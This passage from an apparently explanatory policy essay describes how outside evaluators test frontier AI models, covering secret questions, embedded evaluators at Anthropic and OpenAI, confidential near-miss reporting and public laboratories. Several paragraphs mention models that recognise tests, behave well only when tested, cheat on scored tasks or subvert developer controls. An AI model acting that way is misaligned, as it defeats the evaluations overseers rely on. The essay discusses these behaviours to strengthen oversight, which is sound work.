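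Anyone can test a publicly sold model with secret questions like those Hassabis proposes, but testing an unreleased model usually requires the lab's consent. Sending the questions to the lab's servers also gives the lab a chance to record them, after which they are no longer secret. One solution is to run the test inside sealed hardware that neither side can look into. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this with software called PySyft, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

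Secret tests work best against a lab that prepares its model for known questions. They are less effective against a model that recognises tests in general, since it may identify even a new question as artificial. A lab also can't easily challenge a result if it can't see the questions. The testers could publish their methods from the start and release questions after replacing them.

### Evaluators inside the labs

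Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic gives its evaluator, METR, more freedom than OpenAI does. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic said that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture are off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing what they cover.

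Reuters had reported days earlier that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators published. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier of access, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, still need its approval to publish. Because of the ban on customer data, METR can compare how a model behaves in tests with how it behaves when Anthropic's staff use it, but not when paying customers do.

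OpenAI announced four evaluators on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will send six people for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says they will examine whether training encourages a model to subvert its developer's controls, whether tests can provoke such subversion, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the model, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. The research group Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so its work resembles consulting more than an audit.

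OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but argues that the programme doesn't meet this promise. Apollo's team may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

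The rule on conversations matters because staff often know things that aren't in the records. Suppose an OpenAI engineer told Apollo that managers had ignored a failed test. Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions. That is better than silence, but readers still wouldn't learn what the engineer had said. In Boeing's case, a similar rule could have kept the 2012 simulator session out of an evaluator's report unless the evaluator had found the test data.

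The companies also choose their evaluators. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, already had a joint business group with Anthropic. The article also says a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. It reports that each of the two companies expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, which is different from the $1 billion fee The American Conservative described.

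Embedded evaluation can start without legal compulsion, and it gives outsiders much more than the public interface does. It may also help people notice broken promises sooner. But a lab can still limit the next contract or decline to renew it. METR's June report told readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight, and that warning applies here too. OpenAI had a legal right to block any conclusion that depended on unpublished information, although METR said OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions.

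A law could give evaluators the right to enter, to interview staff in private and to publish their conclusions. Without such a law, the most useful protection is probably a contract that lets evaluators announce what they couldn't examine and why they left. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that embedding evaluators in a company may achieve little if their findings have little influence on its decisions. None of the contracts described so far lets an evaluator stop a training run.

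### Protected reports and public laboratories

Aviation has a way to learn about mistakes that no inspector saw. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to send confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which removes their names. Pilots have a reason to report because the regulator, the FAA, could suspend their licences for breaking a rule, but generally waives the penalty if they broke it by accident and report it within ten days.

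A purely voluntary scheme for AI labs would have less to offer, because the government would have no penalties to waive. It could still promise to keep reports confidential, which may be enough to get labs to share technical warnings that help all of them. Reports that embarrass a lab are more likely to come from its employees, who need protection from their employer. OpenAI dismissed three employees weeks before it announced its evaluators. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this and says the employees broke its rules on sensitive information.

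Whoever is right about the dismissals, employees who hear about them may hesitate to speak to an evaluator. A lab can promise not to retaliate, but it also decides what counts as a breach of its confidentiality rules. Reliable protection therefore requires a law that courts can enforce. California's SB 53 already protects some of the staff who work on the most serious risks.

Public laboratories such as UK AISI and CAISI don't need early access to study how testing works, because they can download an open-weight model, examine its internals and retrain it. For example, researchers could train one copy to behave well only in tests, then see which methods expose it. The results might not apply to larger closed models, and researchers wouldn't have the developer's training records or access to its staff. Still, this is one of the few remedies that address limited knowledge of how testing works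 as well as developers' secrecy.

A public laboratory could also publish a standard rule for scoring a model that cheats, so that two testers wouldn't report 11 hours and 270 hours for the same behaviour. Testers could adopt the rule without a new law. Their results would then be comparable, but they still wouldn't know how much the model could do without cheating.
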